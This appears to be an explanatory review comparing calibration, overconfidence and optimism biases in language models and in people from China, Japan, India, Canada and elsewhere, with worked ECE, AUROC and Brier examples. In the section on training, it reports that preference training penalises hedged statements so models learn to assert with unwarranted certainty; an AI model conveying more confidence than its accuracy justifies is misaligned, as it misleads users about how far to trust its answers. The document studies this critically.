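# Whether judgment biases trained into language models vary across languages and cultures

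## Probability judgments, how they go wrong, and how training shapes them

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. People who use these models as assistants often ask them to judge probabilities, such as how likely a new business is to survive its first year or how sure the model is of its own answer. A judgment bias is a systematic error in one direction in such estimates. Psychologists have studied these biases in people for decades and have compared them between countries. Training leaves biases in language models too, and it is an open question whether these stay the same when the user switches to another language.

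Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. They asked a model in English when the Great Fire of London occurred, and it correctly answered, in French, that the fire lasted from 2 to 6 September 1666. They then asked the same model whether that answer was true and measured the probability it assigned to the word "True". With the wording of the question and answer unchanged, the probability was 1.00 when the instruction to judge the answer was in English or French, and 0.0001 when it was in Chinese.

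Several things could produce such a gap. The language of the instruction might matter, and so might mixing languages, since the words "True" and "False" stayed in English even when the instruction was in Chinese. Chinese text might reflect different cultural habits of expressing certainty. The model might be less proficient in Chinese, or the Chinese translation might differ slightly in meaning. Some of the gap is also due to chance, because this was the widest spread among 109 answers that people had checked. Across all the tests, changing the language of the instruction moved a standard measure of calibration error, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.04.

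Part of any gap between languages may depend on how the test was translated. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same test items in two versions, one translated by people and one by a language model. The models scored higher on the machine version in all 23 combinations of test and language. On Belebele, a reading test, average accuracy was 94.1% on the human version and 97.7% on the machine version.

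### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches the share of answers that prove correct. Of all the answers to which a model attaches 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

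$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of groups, and $n_m$ the number of answers in group $m$.

Discrimination is a different property: how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its overall level. Its usual measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the right one carries more confidence, with a tie counting as half:

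$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Suppose a model answers ten questions as follows.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 15 points too high |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 10 points too high |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 20 points too low |

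The ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14. Average confidence is 66% and accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 6 percentage points. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measure overconfidence this way, as confidence minus accuracy, because the ECE ignores the direction of each gap. For the AUROC, the six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8. Counting each tie as half gives (11 + 4) / 24, or about 0.63.

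Subtracting 6 points from every confidence removes the overall overconfidence and lowers the ECE to about 0.10, but the AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers doesn't change. This kind of correction can fix the overall level of a model's confidence without helping the model tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, describes the limiting case of a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question. All its answers fall into one group, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.30, so the ECE is zero. Its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so the AUROC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A baseline tested by Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) in *Shared Doubt* came close to this. It used only a model's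 overall accuracy rate, and on one set of factual questions it had an ECE of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.50.

A model's ECE can also differ between languages when its AUROC barely changes, so comparing AUROC alone can miss the difference. *MlingConf* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, now several generations old, on general questions in five languages. The model's ECE was 0.23 in English and 0.41 in Thai, but its AUROC was 0.69 in English and 0.68 in Thai.

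### Overconfidence, optimism and hard questions

Psychologists use the word "overconfidence" for three errors. The first is overestimation, as when a student expects 80 marks and gets 65. The second is overplacement, as when she believes she beat most of the class but came in the middle. The third is overprecision, which means giving ranges that are too narrow. If she gives a range of years for each of ten historical events and is 90% sure of each one, about nine of the ranges should contain the true date, but usually fewer do.

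These errors don't always occur together. On a hard test, people often overestimate their own score but still rank themselves below other people, because they notice their own difficulties more than other people's. A claim that one country is more overconfident than another is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which error the study measured. Research on language models mostly compares a model's confidence with its own accuracy, so it offers little evidence about how models rank themselves against others.

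Unrealistic optimism means judging good outcomes too likely, or bad ones too unlikely, relative to either the facts or other people's chances. It differs from overconfidence, which means being too sure of a judgment, regardless of whether the outcome is good or bad. For example, a forecaster who is 90% sure that each of a hundred firms will fail, when only 60 of them do, is both overconfident and pessimistic.

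The ECE cannot detect optimism, since it has no sign. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, therefore asked models about the same scenario twice, once for the chance of success and once for the chance of failure. The two should add up to 100%, a rule known as complementarity. Their score, Skew, is the departure from that rule:

$$\mathrm{Skew}=P(\text{success})+P(\text{failure})-100$$

Skew measures by how much the sum of a model's probabilities for success and failure exceeds or falls short of 100%. On its own, it cannot distinguish an optimistic model from one that overestimates the probability of whichever event the question names, so Cho and Koshiyama's reading of positive Skew as optimism and negative Skew as pessimism needs care. If a model gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, Skew is −15, and it would still be −15 if the two numbers were swapped.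 If a model gives a doomed project a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure, Skew is zero.

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues have now found this hard-easy effect in language models too. They consider the simplest explanation to be that difficulty directly affects accuracy, while confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy and so changes less. This explanation doesn't require vanity or wishful thinking. Suppose confidence moves half as far as accuracy from a midpoint of 75%. When accuracy is 95%, confidence is 85%, which is 10 points too low, and when accuracy is 55%, confidence is 65%, which is 10 points too high.

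The same question can be much harder for a model in one language than in another. In tests by Kyriakou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of one set of questions correctly in English and 14% of them in Japanese. Du and colleagues found that accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower outside English, while confidence was only 1.8 points lower. A model could therefore look more overconfident in languages where it performs worse, even if culture has no effect.

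### How training can raise confidence

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes in three steps. First, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Second, they show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a separate "reward model" to predict those preferences. Third, they adjust the chat model so that its answers get a high predicted reward.

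This recipe doesn't check whether a model's confidence is justified, unless the raters happen to do so. *The Polite Liar* argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so the model learns to assert. Earlier measurements support half of that argument. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with a strengthener (a phrase of certainty, such as "definitely") and −1.86 for statements with a weakener (a phrase of doubt, such as "I think"). The human raters similarly disliked doubt, but did not particularly favour strong claims. Training seems to discourage hedging more than it encourages boldness, and a model can avoid the penalty just by leaving out "I think".

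Numerical confidence also rose after RLHF. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared models before and after RLHF on common-sense questions, asking each to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Before RLHF the ratings were spread across the scale, and afterwards they bunched near the top. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed their methods, so the results are better evidence of how training on preferences can raise confidence than of how confident current models are.

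A trained-in bias is one that training has left in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. It recurs across many prompts and does not depend on one phrasing. It can come from pre-training or post-training. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) traces overconfident wording to both pre-training text and human preferences. Researchers can isolate the contribution of post-training by comparing a base model with its chat version, as Cho and Koshiyama do. A trained-in bias may still differ between languages. A model might learn a habit from mostly English text and ratings and carry it into Hindi in full, in part or not at all.

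### Ways of reading a model's confidence

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compares the four main ways researchers measure a model's confidence, across seven languages.

Researchers calculate token-probability confidence from the probabilities a model assigns to every token, or short piece of text, that could come next. For a question with options A to D, they take the probabilities of the four letters, rescale them to add up to 1, and use the largest as the model's confidence. The probability of "True" in the Great Fire example is a variant of this. Commercial providers often withhold the probabilities this method needs.

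Repeated sampling needs only the model's answers. If a model answers the same question ten times and picks B eight times, its confidence in B is 80%. Verbalised confidence is even simpler, because the model gives a percentage with its answer. Terranova and colleagues noticed that models favour multiples of five, much as people do.

The last way is to look at the model's words, which requires deciding how much confidence they convey. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase conveyed. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than speakers of the other five languages did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most certain ones. A scale that assigns "probably" the same number in every language would not capture these differences.

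Measured calibration depends on how confidence is elicited. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst. When the models had to write free answers, token probabilities had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than confidence expressed in words, at 0.54 against 0.49, though both were very poor. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions, made token probabilities and repeated sampling better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones but worse calibrated, while it improved the calibration of stated percentages and of confidence expressed in words. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reports a similar split after RLHF. The claim that post-training makes models overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how confidence was measured.

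### Prompt language and culture

If a Japanese engineer living in Berlin asks a model, in English, about a French election, the prompt language is English, the user's culture is Japanese (or by now partly German), and the culture in the question is French. Most multilingual tests change only the prompt language, so results from Japanese prompts can easily be mistaken for findings about Japanese users or Japanese culture.

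Models make language and culture harder to separate. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice with no cultural content and gave them to five models in six languages. They translated the answers into English and had another model guess which culture each one reflected. Most of the guesses matched the language of the prompt. Switching languages can therefore introduce a cultural setting the user never mentioned.

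Researchers can separate the effect of a prompt's language from that of the cultural identity it assigns. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave six models a survey of cultural values in English and in Chinese. In each language, they told the model to answer as an American, told it to answer as a Chinese person, or gave it no identity. Switching from English to Chinese brought the answers 15.2% closer to those of Chinese respondents. Keeping the prompt in English and assigning a Chinese identity brought them 29.8% closer. The survey covered values, not probabilities, so these figures don't apply to confidence, but the same design would work for studying it.

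Studies that compare languages need to control separately for the culture each question is about. Xue and colleagues wrote sets of questions about France, China, Japan, Thailand, and Britain and the United States, and asked each set in French, Chinese, Japanese, Thai and English. Llama 3.1 was more accurate when the prompt was in the language of the place in question, but on general knowledge it was usually more accurate in English. If a test consists mostly of American topics, researchers could mistake the model's familiarity with the subject for an effect of English.

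The cleanest comparison of users across languages tests the same people in both languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual speakers the openings of a model's answers to hard trivia questions, some in English and some in their other language. Participants chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. Japanese-English bilinguals were more willing to rely on an answer that began with an expression of doubt when it was in Japanese than when it was in English.

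## Overconfidence in people of different countries

While studying probability judgments in the United States in the 1960s, the psychologist Lawrence Phillips noticed that students from Asia seemed to give different answers from everyone else. He later tested this in Britain with George Wright. Participants chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions and said how sure they were, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. British participants were overconfident, and participants from Hong Kong, Malaysia and Indonesia were more overconfident. The gap appeared among managers and clerks as well as students. It was also there whether the questions were in English or in people's native languages, which is evidence that the language of the questions didn't cause it.

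Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, saw two weaknesses in this work. Some of the questions may have been harder for the Asian participants, which would have raised their overconfidence through the hard-easy effect. The studies also measured only calibration, not discrimination.

### China, Japan and the United States

For their first study, Yates and colleagues recruited 62 people in Beijing, mostly psychology students, and 44 students at the University of Michigan. Both groups answered the same 29 questions, each in their own language. The researchers chose questions they expected to be equally hard in both countries, such as whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates. In a second study, 92 students at Hokkaido University in Japan answered 75 questions of the same kind, and the researchers compared the three groups on sets of 29 questions of similar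 difficulty. These are the medians for each group, where overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy.

| | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correct | 69.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Overconfidence | 13.4 points | 7.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Confidence on right answers minus confidence on wrong ones | 11.7 points | 8.9 points | 9.9 points |

The Chinese participants were almost twice as overconfident as the Americans even though they got slightly more answers right, so the gap can't be due to the questions being harder for them. They said they were 100% certain of nearly half their answers, but only about 83% of those answers were correct. The Japanese students did not differ reliably from the Americans on any measure, which counts against any explanation that treats East Asia as one culture.

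The Chinese participants were also better at discrimination than the Americans. Yates and colleagues combined calibration and discrimination in a single score, the average squared distance between a person's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A standard formula splits the score into three parts:

$$\text{score}=\text{outcome variance}-\text{resolution}+\text{calibration error}$$

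Outcome variance depends only on the share of answers that are right. Resolution measures discrimination, and it grows as accuracy differs more between confidence levels. Calibration error resembles the ECE but squares each gap. Calibration error added 0.0289 to the Chinese group's score and 0.0141 to the American group's, while resolution subtracted 0.0205 and 0.0126. The final scores were 0.2258 and 0.2204, which is not a reliable difference. Both are only slightly better than 0.25, the score of someone who guesses every answer and always reports 50% confidence, and 29% of the Chinese participants and 36% of the Americans did no better than that.

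Like the AUROC, resolution stays the same when people merely report higher numbers for the same feelings of certainty. The Chinese participants' better resolution therefore suggests a real difference in how well people could tell what they knew. The evidence is modest, though. The groups were small, and the Chinese participants chose their confidence from six listed percentages, while the Americans marked theirs on a line. The Chinese participants' confidence also varied more for reasons unrelated to whether they were right, and their resolution was not reliably better than that of the Japanese students.

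A third study tested whether the gap in calibration extended to estimates of quantities. Sixty students at Peking University and 54 at Michigan each estimated 20 quantities, such as the area of Australia or the temperature on a coming day. For each quantity they gave a series of values, choosing the lowest so that the true figure had a 1% chance of being below it and the highest so that it had a 1% chance of being above it. For well-calibrated students, the true figure would fall outside these limits 2% of the time. For quantities that already existed, it fell outside them 59.8% of the time in the Chinese group and 53.8% in the American group. For future quantities, the rates were 53.2% and 41.4%.

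The Chinese students and the Americans both gave ranges that were far too narrow, partly because asking for ranges tends to exaggerate overconfidence. An earlier study by Wright and a colleague suggested that the gap between British and Asian participants did not extend to future events, but Yates and colleagues found no sign that the Chinese students were better calibrated than the Americans about the future. The size of the gap between the Chinese and the Americans is uncertain, since the two groups got some different questions and the Americans did the task at home.

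### Possible explanations

Wright thought that Westerners tend to see uncertainty in degrees, while Asians tend to see things as either certain or unknown. The Chinese participants' heavy use of 100% fits this idea, but the Japanese results don't.

Burns and Luo (2014), in *Over/Under Confidence*, tested the idea within one country. They gave 16 general-knowledge questions, half with two possible answers and half with four, to 774 first-year psychology students at the University of Sydney, whom they grouped by first language. Students with an East Asian first language (Chinese, Japanese or Korean) used the confidence scale in much the same way as native English speakers, although thinking in black and white should have pushed their confidence towards the two ends.

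| First language | Possible answers | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2 | 76.2% | 71.9% | −4.3 points |
| East Asian | 2 | 64.7% | 66.3% | +1.6 points |
| English | 4 | 64.6% | 55.2% | −9.4 points |
| East Asian | 4 | 52.0% | 50.2% | −1.8 points |

The East Asian group was more confident relative to its accuracy than the English speakers were in both formats. It was slightly overconfident with two options and slightly underconfident with four. The English speakers were underconfident in both formats, and their average confidence was further from their accuracy. A researcher who had used only the four-option questions would have concluded that neither group was overconfident.

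Question difficulty could account for much of this gap. The East Asian group got about 12 percentage points fewer answers right than the English speakers, but its confidence was only 5 or 6 points lower, which is consistent with the hard-easy effect. Students with other first languages, such as Arabic and Vietnamese, fell between the two groups in both accuracy and underconfidence. The questions were in English, which may have made them harder for some students, and Burns and Luo say they can't rule out language as the cause.

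The Chinese participants in Beijing were at least as accurate as the Americans, so difficulty doesn't explain the results there. *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments* summarizes earlier research as showing that people in China, India and some other Asian countries, but not Japan, have tended to be more overconfident than Americans. Some of that research controlled for the share of correct answers, so difficulty may not explain those results either.

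Lechuga and Wiebe (2011), in *Culture and Probability Judgment Accuracy*, consider the influence of holistic reasoning. Yates and de Oliveira (2016), in *Culture and decision making*, describe this as a style of thought that pays attention to context and relationships, expects change and tolerates apparent contradictions, whereas analytic thinking focuses on the main object and applies formal logic. The theory doesn't clearly predict more overconfidence. Someone who tolerates contradictions might stay sure of an answer despite knowing a good reason against it, but someone who considers the whole context and expects change might just as easily become less sure. The theory also doesn't easily explain the results from Japan, because psychologists associate holistic thinking with East Asia in general. Yates and de Oliveira warn that researchers often offer such frameworks as explanations without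 testing the link.

People might also differ in how hard they look for reasons why they could be wrong, a habit that some schools may encourage more than others. In their review, Yates and de Oliveira conclude that Japanese people tend to prefer deciding slowly and thoroughly, while Chinese and Korean people prefer deciding faster. That matches the difference between the Japanese and Chinese students in 1989. The results from Hong Kong fit less well, because people there were more indecisive than Westerners in the reviewed studies, yet more overconfident than British people in the studies by Phillips and Wright. Slow decisions are also only an indirect sign that someone is considering counter-arguments, since a person can hesitate for a long time without thinking of any.

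Yates and colleagues suggested that social rewards might matter more than old cultural traditions. They thought technologically advanced economies such as Japan and the United States might reward people for putting accurate numbers on their uncertainty, while Chinese society might reward people more for simply knowing the answer. They cited two American analysts who had worked in China and found their Chinese colleagues uncomfortable accepting uncertainty. The researchers didn't test this explanation. If it is right, results from the 1980s may not describe China today well, because its economy has changed so much since.

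Finally, people in different countries might feel equally sure but report it differently. Researchers can check this by offering real rewards and inferring people's confidence from their bets. Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, found only a few earlier studies that used incentives. In those studies, incentives did not affect Chinese participants' overconfidence, while Americans either became more overconfident or stayed the same. If the Chinese participants had only been exaggerating their certainty, real stakes should have reduced their overconfidence. But a rise among Americans would narrow the gap between the countries, so part of the gap may depend on how much the answer matters to people. The studies also measured overconfidence in very different ways, so their results are hard to combine.

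### Self-ranking with money at stake

In research on how people see themselves, however, East Asians have often been less overconfident than Westerners about their rank among other people, and sometimes underconfident. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (2008) reports a similar difference in how people predict their own behaviour. People from individualist cultures, which stress personal goals over those of the group, overestimated how generously they would act, while people from collectivist cultures were more accurate.

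Many studies of self-ranking rely on group averages. In a 1981 comparison, 93% of American drivers and 69% of Swedish drivers rated themselves as more skilful than the median driver in the room. At most half of each group could be right, but the percentages don't show who was wrong or whether some good drivers rated themselves too low.

Muthukrishna and colleagues developed the Elicitation of Genuine Overconfidence (EGO) procedure to avoid this problem. They tested 319 students: 81 in Japan, 109 in Hong Kong, and 66 Euro-Canadians and 63 East Asian Canadians at one university in Canada. Each student took a maths test and an empathy test, in which they judged emotions from photographs of people's eyes. Before and after each test, students showed where they thought they would rank by spreading ten coins or tokens across ten boxes, one for each tenth of the ranking. A student who expected to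 be somewhat above average might put four coins in the box for the 60th to 69th percentiles and the rest in the boxes on either side.

The researchers randomly assigned students to use real coins or worthless tokens. Students with coins kept those they had placed in the correct box, in one of the four rounds drawn at random. The average position of a student's coins gave the predicted rank, and their spread showed how unsure the student was. The researchers then compared the predicted rank with the real one:

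$$\text{true overplacement}=\text{predicted percentile}-\text{actual percentile}$$

The usual method subtracts 50 from a person's predicted percentile instead of subtracting their actual percentile. A student who predicts the 65th percentile and places in the 75th is therefore counted as overconfident by 15 points, although she underrated herself by 10. True overplacement, the predicted percentile minus the actual one, was as follows in three of the conditions, in percentile points:

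| | Empathy, before the test, tokens | Empathy, before the test, money | Maths, after the test, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro-Canadians | 10.5 | 13.7 | −0.8 |
| East Asian Canadians | 11.1 | 10.9 | −1.5 |
| Hong Kong Chinese | 6.3 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Japanese | −2.5 | 8.9 | 8.6 |

When the reward was tokens, the empathy results matched the earlier research, with the Japanese students judging their rank about right and the Euro-Canadians overrating theirs. When the reward was money, all four groups overrated themselves before the empathy test. After the maths test, the Japanese students with money at stake were the most overconfident group, and the Euro-Canadians were close to accurate. Of the 32 combinations of group, test, timing and reward, 22% showed underconfidence.

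The measurement method could also reverse the ranking of the groups. After the empathy test with money at stake, the Japanese students seemed the least overconfident when the researchers subtracted 50 from each student's predicted rank, but the most overconfident when they subtracted the student's actual rank instead. The Japanese students had performed worse when money was at stake and had not lowered their predictions enough to match.

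Muthukrishna and colleagues conclude that incentives affect cultures differently, but their figures only weakly support this. Monetary incentives raised true overplacement by 11.4 points among the Japanese students and 3.2 points among the Euro-Canadians, and only the Japanese increase was statistically reliable. The increases differed by about 8 points, with a confidence interval from −5 to 21, so the difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that overconfidence changes with the task and with feedback. Taking the test lowered true overplacement by 4 to 8 points in every group except the Japanese, where the drop was too small to be reliable.

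Hong Kong students were less precise than the other groups, spreading their coins or tokens more widely, and more widely still when money was at stake. This was also unexpected. The researchers had expected them to be more precise than the Euro-Canadians because of earlier studies of Chinese participants, such as the Taiwanese participants in *Cross-Cultural Variations in Probability Judgment Accuracy* (Yates, Lee and colleagues, 1998).

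This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier results, because people can be very sure of facts and unsure of how they compare with others. The EGO procedure also can't show how wide a student's spread should have been. Since students earned the most on average by putting all ten coins in the most likely box, a narrow spread could reflect a good betting strategy instead of overconfidence. Students in every group earned little more than they would have by chance, so they seem to have known little about their own rank.

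### Which differences survive

In *Overconfidence Across Cultures*, Moore, Dev and Goncharova (2018) measured all three kinds of overconfidence in people from the United States, Britain, India and China, then compared Americans and Indians again on a new task. The Indian participants overestimated their own performance more. The researchers found no consistent cultural differences in how people ranked themselves or in how precise they claimed to be. The result on precision is important because Yates and colleagues had found excessive precision in the ranges Chinese students gave for quantities.

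Even the same research team reached different conclusions within a few months. *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence*, a conference poster by Moore, Dev and Goncharova from May 2018, reported that people from collectivist cultures were more overprecise, with no systematic differences in overestimation. The article that followed in October reported a difference in overestimation but no consistent difference in precision. A cultural difference that depends so much on the analysis or the choice of data is unlikely to be large and general.

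More recently, Hoffmann and Anwar (2024) surveyed 837 adults in Australia, China, Germany and the United States for *The Influence of Culture on the Lure of Choice, Mental Accounting*. On a scale from 1 to 7, overconfidence scores averaged 4.64 in Australia, 4.63 in the United States, 4.39 in Germany and 4.35 in China. After controlling for age, education, job and cultural values, they found that the Chinese and German participants were less overconfident than the Americans. People with more years of education also scored lower, but the Chinese and American samples had almost the same amount of schooling, so education can't explain the gap.

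These scores are weak evidence about overconfidence, because they come from only three questions and the researchers didn't check any of the answers against the facts. One question asked people to rate their decision-making skills, and another asked how likely they were to cause a car crash compared with being in one that somebody else caused. The third asked for a range that was 98% certain to contain the number of McDonald's restaurants in the world. A narrower range counted as more overconfident even if it contained the right number, so someone who knew the answer well would have scored high for overconfidence.

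The survey is a better test of whether individualism explains national differences, because it measured each person's cultural values instead of inferring them from nationality. Individualism was not reliably linked to the overconfidence score. People who were more accepting of unequal power in society scored lower, but all the factors together explained little of the variation between people.

The national differences found by Yates and colleagues and by Muthukrishna and colleagues may also partly be differences between universities, because almost all their participants were students. The Behavioural Insights Team's *The UK is overconfident* (2024) notes that most research on people's calibration took place in North America, often with university students. The team tested a representative sample of 2,024 British adults on 30 general-knowledge questions and found that they were overconfident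 too.

The best-supported national difference is that Chinese participants have been more overconfident than Americans about their answers to general-knowledge questions, even when they were equally accurate. This difference doesn't extend to Japan, and later research gives little reason to expect it in every kind of judgment. Moore and colleagues also found some evidence, using two different tasks, that Indians overestimate their own performance more than Americans do. The effect of task difficulty is more consistent than either national difference. In both of their studies, difficulty changed how people judged their own scores and ranks in much the same way across cultures.

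## Optimism in people of different countries

Most people expect a better future for themselves than for others like them. The classic evidence is *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Weinstein, 1980). In one of its studies, 258 American college students compared their own chances of 42 events, such as owning a home or dropping out of college, with their classmates' chances. On average, they rated their own chances as higher for good events and lower for bad ones. Weinstein read this as a bias in the group because the students couldn't all have better prospects than average, though any one of them might.

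Weinstein used the direct method, in which people answer a single question about how likely an event is to happen to them compared with the average student. Later studies usually offer seven answers, from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). In the indirect method, people estimate their own chance and the average student's chance separately, usually as percentages, and researchers subtract one from the other. Both methods compare people with their peers, whereas Cho and Koshiyama's paired questions for language models compare the chances of success and failure in the same scenario.

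The two methods can give different answers for the same person. Suppose a student thinks that she and the average student each have a 5% chance of being sued. She shows no bias by the indirect method. But when she is asked the direct question, she may think mainly about how unlikely she is to be sued and answer −2, which counts as optimism.

### Canada, Japan and the United States

Heine and Lehman, in *Cultural Variation in Unrealistic Optimism* (1995), used both methods to test whether this optimism is a Western habit. They expected it to be weaker in Japan because, they argued, people there value fitting into a group more than standing out. Their first study compared 196 students at two Japanese universities with 90 Canadian students of European descent. It covered ten bad events, such as divorce or skin cancer, and five good ones, such as enjoying one's career. For the indirect measure,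 half the students estimated their own chances and the other half estimated the average student's.

The second study, with 105 Japanese and 110 Canadian students, covered only bad events. Half threatened the individual, such as having a heart attack before 50, and half threatened relationships, such as making one's family ashamed. This time every student gave both percentages. In the table, positive numbers mean optimism and negative numbers mean pessimism.

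| | Canadians | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, direct, good events | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Study 1, direct, bad events | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| Study 1, indirect, good events | 14.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Study 1, indirect, bad events | 7.2 points | −0.3 points |
| Study 2, direct, threats to the individual | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| Study 2, direct, threats to relationships | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| Study 2, indirect, threats to the individual | 7.4 points | −12.7 points |
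| Study 2, indirect, threats to relationships | 4.4 points | −18.8 points |

On every measure, the Canadians were optimistic, and more so than the Japanese. Dividing each gap between the two groups by the spread of individual answers gives a standardised difference, and psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Heine and Lehman's test statistics imply differences of roughly 0.7 for bad events and 1.2 for good ones on the direct question in the first study. In the second study, the difference for threats to the individual was about 0.6 by the direct method and 1.5 by the indirect one.

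The Japanese students appeared optimistic or pessimistic depending on how they were asked. In the second study, they were pessimistic when they estimated the chance of the individual threats separately, putting their own at 31.9% and the average student's at 19.3%. But when asked to compare themselves with others directly, the same students said they were less at risk. Heine and Lehman suspected that the direct question exaggerates optimism in both countries, because people who think an event is unlikely to happen to them struggle to keep in mind that it is unlikely for everyone else too.

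Japanese students might also have hidden their optimism out of modesty. One of Heine and Lehman's arguments against this was that modesty should be strongest when people openly compare themselves with others, but the Japanese students were more optimistic on the direct question. That argument is weaker if the direct question inflates optimism for other reasons, which could mask the modesty.

If optimism protects people from frightening thoughts, it should increase with the seriousness of the threat. In the second study, it did so slightly on the direct question, with an average correlation of 0.22 for Canadians and 0.12 for Japanese. On the indirect measure, there was no reliable link in either country, so the evidence for a protective motive also depends on how optimism is measured.

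Chang, Asakawa and Sanna (2001), in *Cultural Variations in Optimistic and Pessimistic Bias*, found that European Americans were more likely than Japanese participants to expect good events to happen to themselves rather than to others. According to Joshi and Carter (2013), in *Unrealistic Optimism*, both groups in that research were optimistic about everyday bad events, but for good events the European Americans showed no optimism and the Japanese were pessimistic. The difference in their expectations of good events therefore came from Japanese pessimism.

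In a follow-up, Chang and Asakawa asked people to compare themselves with a sibling. The European Americans were optimistic about both good and bad events, while the Japanese were pessimistic about bad events and unbiased about good ones. The follow-up also used unusual events instead of everyday ones, so the sibling comparison may not explain why the results changed.

Rose, Endo and colleagues tested whether the gap in optimism between the United States and Japan depends on how the question is asked (*Cultural Differences in Unrealistic Optimism and Pessimism*, 2008). On the direct question, people in both countries were optimistic about rare bad events and pessimistic about common ones. On the indirect questions, the Americans were more optimistic than the Japanese. Rose and colleagues attribute the shared pattern to egocentrism, the habit of thinking about one's own chances and giving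 too little weight to other people's. They attribute the difference on the indirect questions to culturally specific motives.

This explains why Heine and Lehman found some optimism among Japanese students on the direct question. It doesn't explain why the Canadians were more optimistic on the same question, by a wide margin for good events. The method affects the size of the gap between North Americans and Japanese, and may sometimes hide it, but can't account for the whole gap.

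### India and England

If a group-centred culture weakens optimism, Indians should be less optimistic than the English. Joshi and Carter tested this with 200 adults in Pune and Mumbai and 87 administrative staff at an English university. Participants estimated the percentage chance that each of 11 good and 11 bad events would happen to them and to "people like them". Indian advisers suggested many of the events.

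The Indian participants were more optimistic about bad events than the English participants. On average, they rated their own risk 5.9 points below other people's, compared with 3.4 points for the English participants. The standardised difference is about 0.3, much smaller than the gaps between Canada and Japan.

For good events, social class mattered more than country. Better-off Indians rated their own chances 3.7 points above those of people like them, while less well-off Indians rated theirs 2.6 points below. The English participants showed no reliable bias in either direction. A study would therefore have made Indians look optimistic or pessimistic about good events depending on whether it sampled only professionals in Pune or only clerical workers in Mumbai.

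These results count against a simple contrast between individualist and collectivist countries. Joshi and Carter also discuss a 15-country study by Loughnan and colleagues, in which income inequality was a better predictor than individualism of how far people rated their own traits above average. Inequality doesn't explain the Indian results either, because India and the United Kingdom were similarly unequal on the usual measure.

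### Apparent optimism in unbiased people

Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, raised a more basic objection: people with no bias at all can produce results that look optimistic. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK develop. Imagine that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will get the disease answer +3 on the direct question, the highest score available. The other 94% know that they are less at risk than average and answer −1. The average answer is

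$$0.06\times 3+0.94\times(-1)=-0.76$$

A researcher would read −0.76 as optimism, although every answer is correct. For the average to be zero, the people who will get cancer would have to answer nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else, but the scale stops at 3. The indirect method avoids this problem. Six people in a hundred would put their own chance at 100% and the rest would say 0%, so the average would be 6%, the same as their estimate for the average person.

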